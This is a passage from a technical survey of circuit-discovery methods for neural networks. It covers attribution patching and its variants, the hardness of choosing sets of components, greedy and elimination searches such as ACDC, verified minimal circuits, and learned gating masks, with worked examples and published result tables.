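The errors given here are for the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. For GPT-2 on IOI, the error was 18% with plain attribution patching, 12% with one correction, and 3% with the replacement divided into five small steps and each step corrected. For Pythia-410M on IOI, one correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, because the replacement was too large a change for two terms of the expansion to approximate well, and five corrected steps reduced it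 to 18%. For Gemma-2-9B on factual questions, five corrected steps reduced the error only from 61% to 57%.

### EAP-IG and RelP

Integrated gradients, an older method for scoring input variables, averages the gradient along the straight line between the two values instead of taking it at one end. The method rests on the fact that the slopes along a path add up to the total change:

$$L(a') - L(a) = (a'-a)^\top \int_0^1 \nabla_a L\big(a + t(a'-a)\big)\,dt.$$

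Hanna and colleagues combined integrated gradients with EAP to make EAP-IG. They blend the token vectors of the two prompts in $T$ proportions, calculate the gradients for each blend, and use the average in place of EAP's single gradient. Five blends were enough in their tests. The blends have non-zero gradients under KL divergence, so EAP-IG can use that measure.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on where the points are placed. With five steps, the points that Hanna and colleagues use give 2.70 in the GELU example, where the true value is 3.15. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) instead places each point in the middle of its step, which gives 3.16 in the same example without extra computation.

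The example makes EAP-IG look more accurate than it would be in a real network, because the example has only one component. In a network, blending the prompts changes every component at once, whereas activation patching changes only one. EAP-IG therefore does not converge to the activation-patching score, however many steps it takes. Following a separate path for each head would remove this discrepancy, but Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more.

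In 2024, Hanna and colleagues compared circuits from EAP, EAP-IG and exact activation patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on every task, and on country–capital questions they led by at least 0.2 at every circuit size. But on IOI, with logit difference as the metric, circuits from both approximations levelled off at a faithfulness of 0.6, while those from exact patching quickly exceeded 0.8. EAP-IG's scores were not consistently closer than EAP's to the true effects, and its ranking of all the edges was less accurate. It did better on the top 50 or so edges, which small circuits depend on.

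Relevance patching (RelP), described by Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues in *RelP* (2025), uses a single backward pass but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes a network's output backwards over its inputs by a fixed rule for each type of layer. GELU multiplies its input $x$ by a factor that depends on $x$, and LayerNorm divides the residual stream by its standard deviation. The rules treat both the factor and the standard deviation as constants. Linear layers keep their ordinary gradient. RelP takes the same amount of computation as attribution patching.

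In the GELU example RelP gives 0.63, which has the right sign but is still five times too small. In real models it does much better. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured the correlation between estimated and true effects on 100 pairs of IOI prompts:

| Model | MLP outputs, attribution patching | MLP outputs, RelP | Attention outputs, attribution patching | Attention outputs, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
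| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 |

The gains were largest for MLP layers in the GPT-2 models. For attention outputs, attribution patching was already good in most models, and RelP did slightly worse in GPT-2 small. Both methods were weak on Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the test. On subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, with learned features as the units, RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from ten-step integrated gradients. Unlike plain gradients, RelP requires the user to choose suitable rules for each architecture.

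Another approach is to measure a few effects exactly and use the errors to correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that, on a single prompt, the errors in the estimates for many components have the same sign. They patch a small representative sample, shift all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error, and use the remaining computing time to patch the components with the largest estimates. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only to patch the components with the largest estimates. They caution that accurate estimates of single components' effects do not imply that the components form a faithful circuit.

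### From edge scores to a connected circuit

Keeping the top $k$ edges can leave some that are disconnected from the input or output and so do nothing. Suppose the edge from head X to head Y has the highest score, but the edges from the input to X and from Y to the output have low scores. A small circuit would include the edge from X to Y without any route into X or out of Y. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) warns that EAP often produces "broken" circuits of this kind, because a saturated component has a gradient near zero even when the output depends on it.

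Hanna and colleagues build the circuit backwards from the output. At each step they consider only edges that lead into a component already in the circuit, and add the edge with the highest absolute score along with the component it comes from. This gives every component a route to the output, but not necessarily one from the input, so they then repeatedly remove components with no incoming or no outgoing edges until no such components remain. They calculate the scores only once, at the start, so the procedure does not account for how edges affect one another's value.

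The final removal can delete every edge. On subject–verb agreement, this happened to EAP's circuits at budgets of 100 and 200 edges. EAP had given a low score to an edge needed for the task, from the token vectors to the first MLP layer, and many of the heads it chose had no incoming edges. The circuit was completely unfaithful until the budget reached 1,000 edges.

### What single scores leave out

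In the four-component example, $f(S)$ is 6 if A or B is in $S$, plus 4 if both C and D are. Removing one component at a time from the full network gives A, B, C and D the scores 0, 0, 4 and 4. A and B score 0 because removing either one leaves the other, which is enough to keep the 6. Keeping the two highest-scoring components therefore selects C and D, and $f(\{C, D\})$ is 4, although $f(\{A\})$ is 6.

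To calculate gradients, let each component have a gate between 0 (off) and 1 (on), written $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and let

$$f = 6\,\big[1 - (1-a)(1-b)\big] + 4cd.$$

This agrees with the original $f$ whenever all the gates are 0 or 1. The gradient is $6(1-b)$ for A and $4d$ for C. With every gate at 1, the gradients are again 0, 0, 4 and 4. Attribution patching therefore makes no error in this example, but its two highest-scoring components are still a bad choice.

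We can also average each gate's gradient along the path from all off to all on, with every gate at the same value $t$. A's gradient is $6(1-t)$, which averages 3, and C's is $4t$, which averages 2. The scores for A, B, C and D are 3, 3, 2 and 2, which add up to the full network's score of 10. But the top three are A, B and either C or D, and together they score only 6.

| Components kept | Removal scores | Path-averaged scores | Best possible |
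|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A better scoring formula would not help. A and B have identical roles in the network, so any formula based on those roles scores them equally, and the same goes for C and D. If A and B rank higher, the top three contain a redundant copy and only one of C and D. If C and D rank higher, the top two miss the largest contribution. The order A, C, D, B would give the best set for every budget, but B belongs last only because A is already in the set. A score for B alone cannot reflect that, and a score for C alone cannot reflect that C is worth 4 with D and nothing without it.

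Real networks have both kinds of dependence. GPT-2 small has redundant backup heads, so patching one name mover understates its normal effect. Vig and colleagues found that some components in their gender-bias experiments amplify each other's effects. Zhang and Wang note that the effect of patching several components together includes a term for each pair, which single scores omit.

### When a ranking is good enough

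A ranking works well if a few components have large, nearly independent effects and the rest have almost none. On IOI in GPT-2, attribution patching's top 20 heads included 19 of the 20 with the largest true effects. Zhang and Wang single out head 11 in layer 4, which detects repeated names and ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by estimated effect. The two rankings agreed less closely over all heads, with Kendall correlations between 0.35 and 0.72 depending on the model and task (1 is perfect agreement). Attribution patching is thus better at finding the most important heads than at ordering the others.

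Scoring each component alone is also useful as a filter before a method that needs more compute. Kramár and colleagues patch the components in turn, starting with those with the highest estimated effects, to remove false positives. They then patch random subsets of the remaining components to put a limit on how large a missed effect could be. Syed and colleagues got better results on the docstring task by running ACDC on the edges EAP had kept than by using EAP alone.

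Plotting faithfulness against $k$ reveals problems with the ranking. If the effects are nearly independent, the curve rises steeply and then levels off, because each new component adds less than the one before. A long flat stretch followed by a jump suggests that the ranking has separated components that need each other, or has filled the selection with copies. In the four-component example, ranking by path-averaged scores gives 6, 6, 6 and then 10 as $k$ goes from 1 to 4. A large loss from removing several low-scoring components together also indicates a problem. A and B each have a removal score of 0, but removing both causes a loss of 6.

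A flat curve can also come from bad estimates, as EAP's did on subject–verb agreement. Repeating the selection on a small model with exact activation-patching scores shows which cause is responsible. On IOI, exact scores gave much better circuits, so the approximation had caused the problem. But when GPT-2 small had to name the category a word belongs to, circuits built from exact scores did worse than EAP-IG's circuit with KL divergence, which became fully faithful at 2,000 edges. More accurate scores would therefore not have improved EAP-IG's circuit on this task. Hanna and colleagues suspect that EAP-IG may have done so well partly by leaving out heads that work against the right answer.

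## Searching over sets of components

A search that measures $f(S)$ for whole sets can detect joint effects that scores for single components miss. But there are too many sets to test them all. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form about $7.7 \times 10^{14}$ sets of ten, and testing these at a thousand sets per second would take more than 24,000 years. Practical methods test a tiny fraction of the sets and differ in what they can guarantee about the rest.

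### Hardness results

No algorithm can avoid this amount of computation if $f$ can be any function. Suppose one set of ten heads scores 10 and every other set scores 0. Testing a wrong set only rules out that set, so a search has to test about half of the sets on average to find the right one.

Finding the smallest set of components that achieves the full score is hard even for some very simple networks. Suppose each component in the first layer outputs 1 when intact and 0 when ablated. Each unit in the second layer outputs 1 if at least one of the components it reads is intact, and the score $f$ is the number of units that output 1. A set of intact components achieves the full score when every unit reads at least one of them, so finding the smallest such set is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. An algorithm that solved every instance in polynomial time would prove that P = NP, which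 most computer scientists believe is false.

Sparse approximation, which means approximating a target vector by a weighted sum of at most $k$ columns of a matrix, is also NP-hard. A statistician faces this problem when choosing ten predictors of blood pressure. In *Data-Efficient Structured Pruning via Submodular Optimization*, El Halabi, Srinivas and Lacoste-Julien (2022) credit the proof to Natarajan (1995) and face the same problem when choosing which neurons of a single layer to keep.

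The difficulty of the search depends on which circuit one asks for. The set cover example shows that finding the smallest faithful circuit is intractable in general, assuming P ≠ NP. A much weaker requirement is easy to meet. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) defines a faithful circuit as quasi-minimal if it has at least one component whose removal breaks it. With the components in any fixed order, the circuit made of the first $m$ fails at $m = 0$ and passes when it includes all of them, so at some point adding one component turns a failure into a pass. The circuit that passes there is quasi-minimal, because removing the component just added breaks it. Binary search finds such a point in 8 tests for 144 heads, or 15 tests for 32,491 edges.

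The result may be of little use. In the four-component example, with a required score of 10 and the order A, B, C, D, binary search returns all four components. This circuit is quasi-minimal because removing D breaks it, but A or B could still be removed without breaking it.

*Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) reports proofs that understanding circuits is computationally hard even without the usual practical obstacles, and that the task is inapproximable. These proofs concern the worst case, so a particular trained network may be much easier to search. A method that relies on this needs $f$ to have some property that makes the search easier.

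### Greedy selection and diminishing returns

The property that researchers most often look for is diminishing returns. Write the gain from adding component $x$ to a set $S$ as

$$\Delta(x \mid S) = f(S \cup \{x\}) - f(S).$$

The function $f$ is submodular if $\Delta(x \mid S) \ge \Delta(x \mid T)$ whenever $T$ contains all of $S$ and $x$ is not in $T$. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith, 2026) illustrates this with sensors that each cover a disc of ground. A new sensor adds less area when other sensors already cover part of its disc. The covered area is also monotone, meaning that adding a sensor never reduces it.

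The forward greedy algorithm starts with the empty set and repeatedly adds the component with the largest gain. Choosing ten heads out of 144 takes 1,395 tests. If $f$ is monotone and submodular and the empty set scores 0, the chosen set scores at least $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) of the best possible score for a set of that size.

The proof is short. Let $O$ be the best set of size $k$ and $S$ the current selection. Then

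$$f(O) - f(S) \;\le\; f(S \cup O) - f(S) \;\le\; \sum_{x \in O} \Delta(x \mid S).$$

The first inequality follows from monotonicity and the second from diminishing returns. The sum has at most $k$ non-zero terms, so some component closes at least $1/k$ of the gap between $f(S)$ and $f(O)$, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After $k$ steps, the remaining gap is at most $(1 - 1/k)^k f(O)$, which is less than $f(O)/e$.

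Weak submodularity relaxes the second inequality. It requires only that the separate gains add up to at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the joint gain:

$$\sum_{x \in T} \Delta(x \mid S) \;\ge\; \gamma\,\big[f(S \cup T) - f(S)\big]$$

for all sets $S$ and $T$ with no component in common. The number $\gamma$ is the submodularity ratio. It lies between 0 and 1 for a monotone function, and equals 1 if the function is submodular. Each greedy step now closes at least $\gamma/k$ of the gap, so the guarantee becomes $1 - e^{-\gamma}$. That is 39% of the optimum at $\gamma = 0.5$, under 10% at $\gamma = 0.1$, and nothing at $\gamma = 0$.

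### Whether networks have diminishing returns

El Halabi and colleagues proved weak submodularity for a method that keeps $k$ neurons of a layer and refits the next layer's weights so that the next layer's inputs change as little as possible. Their score is monotone because the fit can always give an unhelpful neuron a weight of zero. The ratio $\gamma$ is above zero if the activations of any $2k$ neurons are linearly independent across the sample inputs, which is likely when there are more inputs than neurons. Calculating their lower bound on $\gamma$ is NP-hard.

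The aim there is to compress the network, and refitting the weights merges the dropped neurons' contributions into the remaining neurons. A circuit has to use the network's original weights. If one of its heads pushes towards the wrong name, the weights can't be refitted to cancel that effect, so the proof doesn't apply to circuits.

The four-component example isn't even weakly submodular. Adding C or D alone to {A} gains nothing, but adding both gains 4, so $\gamma = 0$. Transformers have many similar dependencies. For example, a head that detects a repeated name is useless without later heads that read its output. Edges depend on each other even more, since an edge contributes nothing until the circuit has a complete path through it.

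Self-repair is when the remaining components compensate for an ablated one, as GPT-2 small's backup heads do for its name movers. Suppose components A and B back each other up. When we build a circuit by adding components, this is consistent with diminishing returns, because adding B raises performance by 6 if A is absent and by nothing if A is already present. When we ablate components from the full network, the returns increase instead, because removing either one alone has no effect but then removing the other lowers performance by 6. Self-repair therefore breaks submodularity for any method that scores a set by the effect of ablating or patching it.

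### Selecting attention heads for gender bias

Vig and colleagues scored sets in this way in 2020, in an early explicit use of subset selection on attention heads. They used sentences from WinoBias and Winogender, two datasets for measuring gender bias in how models resolve pronouns. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The model can continue with "was caring", which implies that "she" is the nurse and fits the stereotype, or "was screaming", which implies that "she" is the farmer. They kept this prompt but gave a chosen set of heads the attention weights they have when the last word is "he". The set's score was the relative change in the ratio of the two continuations' probabilities.

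They compared ranking the heads by their separate effects with greedy selection, and counted how many heads it took to match the effect of changing every head at once:

| Model | Heads | Share needed on Winogender | Share needed on Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 distilled | 72 | 4% | 6% |
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 4% | 7% |
| GPT-2 medium | 384 | 5% | 8% |
| GPT-2 large | 720 | 4% | 6% |

In GPT-2 small on Winobias, ten heads were enough to match the effect of all 144, and the first six came from layers 4 and 5. The other 134 may still have effects that partly cancel one another. Vig and colleagues describe their objective as "clearly non-monotonic" because many heads reduce the effect. They also note that it lacks diminishing returns, so the 63% guarantee doesn't apply. A randomised version of greedy has a guarantee of $1/e$, about 37%, for submodular functions that aren't monotone, but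 Vig and colleagues preferred the ordinary version because its results are easier to interpret.

Heads were an easy case for simple methods, such as ranking them by their separate effects, because the heads interacted little. Across the GPT-2 models, the sum of the heads' separate effects differed from their joint effect by at most 11.3%.

Neurons, by contrast, did not show diminishing returns, under which their joint effect could not exceed the sum of their separate effects. On prompts such as "The nurse said that", the separate effects of all neurons in GPT-2 small added up to 4.0, but their joint effect was 112.3. The submodularity ratio for sets this large is therefore at most 0.036. Even for a monotone function, that ratio would guarantee only that greedy selection reaches 3.5% of the best possible value.

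Part of this gap probably comes from the choice of measure. The score is a relative change in a ratio of probabilities, and effects that add in logits multiply in ratios. Many small effects totalling 4.0 in logits would multiply the ratio by $e^4$, or about 55, which is a relative change of about 54. This check is rough because the published figures are averages over prompts, but it suggests that a score based on logits would show much weaker interaction.

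Greedy selection required too much computation for the neurons, so Vig and colleagues ranked them and added them in groups of 96. About 4% of the neurons matched the full effect.

### Backward elimination and ACDC

Backward elimination starts with everything and removes what it can. Components that need each other are then all present at the start, so the search can detect their joint value. ACDC, by Conmy and colleagues, applies this approach to edges:

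1. Choose a set of prompts with counterfactual versions, an output measure such as the KL divergence from the full network, and a threshold $\tau$.
2. Put every edge in the circuit, and visit the components in order from the output back to the input.
3. At each component, take one incoming edge and replace the activation it carries with the counterfactual one. Edges removed earlier keep their replacements.
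4. If the divergence rises by less than $\tau$, leave the edge out permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Repeat for the other incoming edges, then move to the next component that still has a path to the output.

One pass over GPT-2 small takes at most 32,491 tests. Forward greedy would take about 32 million to build a circuit of 1,000 edges.

The threshold limits how much the divergence can rise at each step, but not how much it rises in total. If removing each of 1,000 edges adds 0.001 to the divergence and $\tau$ is 0.002, ACDC removes all of them, and the divergence rises by 1. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a version of elimination that avoids this by testing the whole remaining circuit against a fixed limit. Neither version lets the user set the circuit's size directly, so the user has to try several thresholds to reach a given size.

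The four-component example shows how the two directions of search differ. Forward greedy search first takes A or B, for a score of 6. If it takes A, adding any one of B, C and D leaves the score at 6. A version that stops when no addition raises the score returns {A}. A version with a budget of three must choose arbitrarily at the second step and reaches 10 only if it picks C or D. If it picks B, it ends with 6, less than 63% of the optimum.

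Elimination with a required score of 10 always keeps C and D. It removes whichever of A and B it tests first, because the other is still there. The order of testing also affects the circuits ACDC finds for IOI.

| Search | Order of tests, or choice at a tie | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, stops when nothing helps | A at the first tie | {A} | 6 |
| Greedy, budget of three | Alphabetical | {A, B, C} | 6 |
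| Elimination, must keep 10 | A before B | {B, C, D} | 10 |
| Elimination, must keep 10 | B before A | {A, C, D} | 10 |
| Elimination, must keep 4 | A, B, C, D | {C, D} | 4 |

The last row shows a weakness of elimination. With a required score of 4, it removes A and then B, and has to keep both C and D, even though A alone would have scored 6. Elimination can remove the best component early because a backup is present, then remove the backup because the remaining components still meet the requirement.

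### Provable guarantees

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* describes what one can prove about the size of a circuit using such searches. The tests here classify a circuit only as faithful or not faithful.

| Type of minimality | Requirement | Tests for $n$ components |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks the circuit | About $\log n$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | Up to about $n^2$ |
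| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $n$, if the test is monotone |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller faithful circuit exists anywhere in the network | No efficient method for all cases |

A faithfulness test is monotone if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. With a monotone test, a single pass of elimination finds a subset-minimal circuit, because a component whose removal made the circuit unfaithful early in the pass also can't be removed from the smaller final circuit. Without monotonicity, a component that was necessary early on may become removable later, so the search has to repeat its passes until no single component can be removed. Even then, the circuit is only guaranteed to be locally minimal, since removing several components at once might still leave it faithful.

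The usual tests of faithfulness aren't monotone, because an added head may push the output towards the wrong answer. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* constructs a monotone test from two requirements. First, the circuit's output must stay within a tolerance $\delta$ of the network's for every input in a continuous region, such as all small changes to a given image. Second, it must stay within $\delta$ when the components outside the circuit take any values that inputs in a second region can produce. The second region must include the first, and the test must allow any mixture of values from different inputs.

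If a circuit passes the test, adding components to it cannot make it fail, because the test already covers every value that an outside component could take, including its real value. For the same reason, any head that can change the output by more than $\delta$ must be in the circuit, even if it pushes the output away from the right answer.

No finite number of samples can establish these requirements, so the method uses a neural network verifier, a program that proves statements about all inputs in a region. It places a copy of the circuit next to the full network, feeds both the same input, and asks the verifier whether any input in the region makes their outputs differ by more than $\delta$. The experiments used small vision networks, with neurons as the units for handwritten digits (MNIST) and convolutional filters for the other datasets. This table compares circuits tested on sampled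 inputs with circuits verified over the whole input region, with removed parts set to zero in both cases:

| Dataset | Sampled circuits that hold over the region | Verified circuits that hold | Average size, sampled and verified | Average time in seconds, sampled and verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 100% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 0.23 and 2,971 |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 100% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 0.31 and 612 |
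| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 100% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 0.11 and 991 |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 100% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 0.01 and 180 |

More than half of the sampled circuits on each dataset failed for some input close to the ones used to find them, although verified circuits needed at most about three more components on average. The proof covers only the chosen regions and tolerance, and it establishes behavioural but not mechanistic faithfulness. Current verifiers also can't handle state-of-the-art models or language models like those studied in the rest of this literature.

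Finding the smallest faithful circuit (cardinal minimality) requires a different search, which uses blocking sets. A set of components is a blocking set if every circuit that contains none of them fails. With a required score of 10, the minimal blocking sets in the four-component example are {C}, {D} and {A, B}. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set. Under a monotone test, the smallest set that does so is the smallest faithful circuit.

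The algorithm looks for blocking sets of size one, then two, and so on. The first round finds {C} and {D}, so a faithful circuit needs at least two components. The algorithm tries {C, D}, which fails. The second round adds {A, B}. The next candidate, {A, C, D} or {B, C, D}, passes and is therefore as small as possible. Choosing the candidate is another NP-complete problem, but modern solvers can often solve it in practice.

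Self-repair increases the computation this search needs. A component with two exact backups gives a blocking set of size three, and each further exact backup adds one. The experiments stopped at size three. Even the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form nearly 500,000 sets of up to three heads. Stopping early still gives a valid lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit, but the candidate circuit may fail the test.

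### Searching for every minimal circuit

Elimination returns one circuit even if several are equally valid. Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, try to find them all. They define a minimal witness, or subset-minimal circuit, as a sufficient set with no smaller sufficient set inside it. In the four-component example, {A, C, D} and {B, C, D} are the two minimal witnesses for a score of 10.

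The method trains a policy, a model that proposes random sets of components, using only whether each proposed set passes the test. The reward is hard to choose because the policy can always propose the full network if every passing set earns the same reward, but settles on a single smallest passing set if smaller sets earn more. Tsui and colleagues instead reward each proposal for what it adds to a batch. If the test is monotone, every set that contains a passing set also passes. A passing proposal's reward is the total weight of the sets that contain it but no other passing proposal in the batch, where a set's weight is its probability when each component is included independently with probability 0.7.

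Suppose a batch contains {A, C, D}, {B, C, D} and the full set. The full set gets zero reward because either of the other two already proves it sufficient. The two smaller sets each get $0.7^3 \times 0.3$, or about 0.10, because no other proposal proves that set sufficient. A duplicate of either smaller set would reduce the reward for both copies to zero.

Two guarantees apply when the test is monotone. When the number of components is small enough to compare all the sets, an exact planner based on the same reward finds every minimal witness. For larger problems, suppose there are $L$ witnesses and the policy proposes each with probability at least $\epsilon$. A batch of $K$ proposals then contains them all with probability at least $1 - L e^{-K\epsilon}$. With ten witnesses, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 1,000 proposals, this bound is 99.95%, but it does not guarantee that training will produce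 such a policy. On logical formulas with 14 variables and about 18 known witnesses each, the trained policy found 67% of the witnesses, compared with 24% for the best alternatives.

Tsui and colleagues then applied the method to Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 448 attention heads and 28 MLP layers. They took prompts from ten subjects in MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. A circuit passed if its KL divergence from the full model was less than 20% of the divergence with every component replaced. This test isn't always monotone, so neither guarantee applies, and they counted only circuits that failed whenever any single component was removed. These circuits are locally minimal, but a smaller circuit inside one of them may also pass.

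The search found an average of 8.9 such circuits per subject. For one subject it found 14, with a median size of 55 components. Those 14 circuits contained 189 different components in total, only seven of which appeared in every circuit.

On new questions, each circuit's score was 1 minus the ratio of its divergence from the full model to the divergence when every component is replaced, so 1 means a perfect match. Circuits from the new method averaged 0.38 and those from ACDC 0.42, while no other method exceeded 0.15. Testing whole sets therefore worked much better than ranking components. The new method found more circuits than ACDC, but they were no better. To pass, a circuit had to score above 0.8 on the prompts used for the search. Circuits from both methods scored only about half that on new questions from the same subjects, so a circuit can be sufficient and locally minimal on one set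 of prompts without being sufficient for the task.

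## Learning which components to keep by gradient descent

ACDC tests edges one at a time and never restores an edge it has removed. Gradient descent instead gives every component an adjustable gate and adjusts all the gates together at each step, and a gate that has almost closed can open again. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the gates, so the computation per step hardly depends on how many there are. But gradient descent needs quantities that change smoothly, whereas a component is either in the circuit or not.

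### From a choice to a probability

Let $g_j$ be 1 if component $j$ is in the circuit and 0 if not, and let $\mathcal{L}(g)$ be a faithfulness loss, such as the KL divergence between the full network's outputs and the circuit's. The aim is to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(g) + \lambda \sum_j g_j,$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of keeping one more component. To make this continuous, let each gate be open with probability $\pi_j$ and minimise the expected value:

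$$\mathbb{E}\,[\mathcal{L}(g)] + \lambda \sum_j \pi_j.$$

If the gates are independent, the expected value is linear in each $\pi_j$, so it always has a minimum where every probability is 0 or 1. Optimizing over probabilities instead of choosing a set directly therefore doesn't change the best set.

The penalty is easy to differentiate, but the expected loss is not. Calculating it exactly would require running the network once for every possible mask, and a sampled gate of 0 or 1 has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in $\pi_j$ almost never changes the sample. Some estimators use only the sampled losses, but Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) point out in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* that these estimators have high variance. They propose a gate that varies continuously but is often exactly 0 or exactly 1, and they train the gates together with the weights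 to make image classifiers smaller. Researchers looking for circuits freeze the weights and train only the gates.

### The hard concrete gate

Each gate has one learned parameter, $\log \alpha$. On every training step, the method samples a value for the gate as follows:

1. Draw $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and calculate $s = \sigma\big((\log u - \log(1-u) + \log\alpha)/\beta\big)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. A lower temperature $\beta$ puts more of the samples near 0 and 1.
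2. Stretch the result to a slightly wider interval: $\bar{s} = s(\zeta - \gamma) + \gamma$, usually with $\gamma = -0.1$ and $\zeta = 1.1$.
3. Clip it back: $g = \min(1, \max(0, \bar{s}))$.

All the randomness is in $u$, which doesn't depend on $\log\alpha$, so backpropagation can calculate how the gate changes with $\log\alpha$. The stretching is necessary because $s$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, so no gate would close completely without it.

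The gate is non-zero when $\bar{s} > 0$, which means $s > -\gamma/(\zeta-\gamma)$. Applying the inverse of the sigmoid to both sides gives

$$\log u - \log(1-u) > \beta \log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta} - \log\alpha.$$

The left side exceeds any number $x$ with probability $\sigma(-x)$, so

$$P(g \neq 0) = \sigma\Big(\log\alpha - \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\Big).$$

The penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of the gates' probabilities of being non-zero. For a gate with $\log\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 2/3$, this probability is $\sigma(-\tfrac{2}{3}\log\tfrac{0.1}{1.1}) = \sigma(1.60)$, or about 0.83. The gate is exactly 0 with probability 0.17, exactly 1 with probability 0.17, and partly open about two thirds of the time. Its average value is 0.5, but it adds 0.83 to the sum. An L1 penalty on the gate values would pull every gate downwards, whereas this penalty is the same for a gate at 0.2 as for a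 gate at 1.

### The Gumbel-sigmoid gate

DiscoGP, the method of Yu and colleagues, uses a gate that is always 0 or 1 when the network runs. With a learned parameter $l$, a temperature $\tau$ and two uniform random numbers $U_1$ and $U_2$,

$$s = \sigma\Big(\frac{l - \log(\log U_1/\log U_2)}{\tau}\Big), \qquad g = 1 \text{ if } s > 0.5, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

This noise has the same distribution as $\log u - \log(1-u)$, so the gate opens with probability $\sigma(l)$, which is 0.5 at $l = 0$. The rounding step has a gradient of zero, so the straight-through estimator uses $g$ in the forward pass and treats it as $s$ in the backward pass. This makes the gradient biased, because it estimates the difference in loss between an open and a closed gate from the slope at only one of those two points.

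Attribution patching makes the same approximation, and the connection is close. If a closed edge carries its counterfactual value, the slope of the loss with respect to the gate from $u$ to $v$ is

$$(z_u - z'_u)^\top \nabla_v \mathcal{L},$$

which is the EAP score with its sign reversed. EAP calculates this once, with every other edge intact. Training a mask recalculates it at every step with the other gates in their current state, so the score of one edge can depend on which others are open.

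### The effect of λ

In the four-component example, the loss can be the shortfall from the full score, $10 - f(S)$. The objective is then $(10 - f(S)) + \lambda|S|$:

| Set | Shortfall | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 | **10** |
| {A} | 4 | 5 | **7** | 11 |
| {A, C} | 4 | 6 | 10 | 18 |
| {A, C, D} | 0 | **3** | 9 | 21 |
| All four | 0 | 4 | 12 | 28 |

The best set has three members if $\lambda$ is below 2, one if it is between 2 and 6, and none if it is above 6. No value of $\lambda$ makes a pair the best set. This does no harm here, because the best pair scores no more than A alone. But a pair would have to score more than 8, the midpoint between the scores for one and three components, to be the best set, so even a pair that scored 7.9 would never be chosen. A user who needs exactly $k$ components may therefore find that no $\lambda$ gives that size.

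Even with a suitable $\lambda$, gradient descent may not reach the best set. If the four gates are open with probabilities $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, the expected score is the formula used earlier for partly open gates, so the objective's slope is $\lambda - 6(1-b)$ for A and $\lambda - 4d$ for C. Let $\lambda = 1$ and start every gate at 0.5. All four slopes are negative, so all four gates begin to open. A and B rise together until both reach 5/6, where their slopes are zero. But if A is slightly ahead, B's slope becomes positive and B closes, which makes A more valuable. A tiny difference in the starting values or the noise therefore determines which of the two redundant components appears in the circuit.

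C and D have the opposite problem. If both start at 0.2, C's slope is $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$, so both gates close and training ends with A or B alone, although adding C and D would improve the objective. Starting with gates mostly open and delaying the penalty both help. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) keeps $\lambda$ at zero for the first quarter of training and raises it steadily over the next half.

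### Four methods

Cao and colleagues call their method subnetwork probing. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) applies the same gate to edges. The table compares these two methods with DiscoGP and the node pruning method from *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*.

| Method | What has a gate | Replacement for removed parts | Loss apart from size | Control of size | Largest model in the main results |
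|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing | Weights, neurons or matrices | Zero | Error on task labels | λ | BERT-base |
| Edge Pruning | Edges and nodes | Counterfactual value | KL divergence | Target sparsity | CodeLlama-13B |
| DiscoGP | Edges and weights | Zero | Error on the network's own answer, plus completeness | λ | GPT-2 small |
| Node pruning | Layers, heads and neurons | Counterfactual value | KL divergence, plus a margin between right and wrong answers | λ | Llama-3.1-8B |

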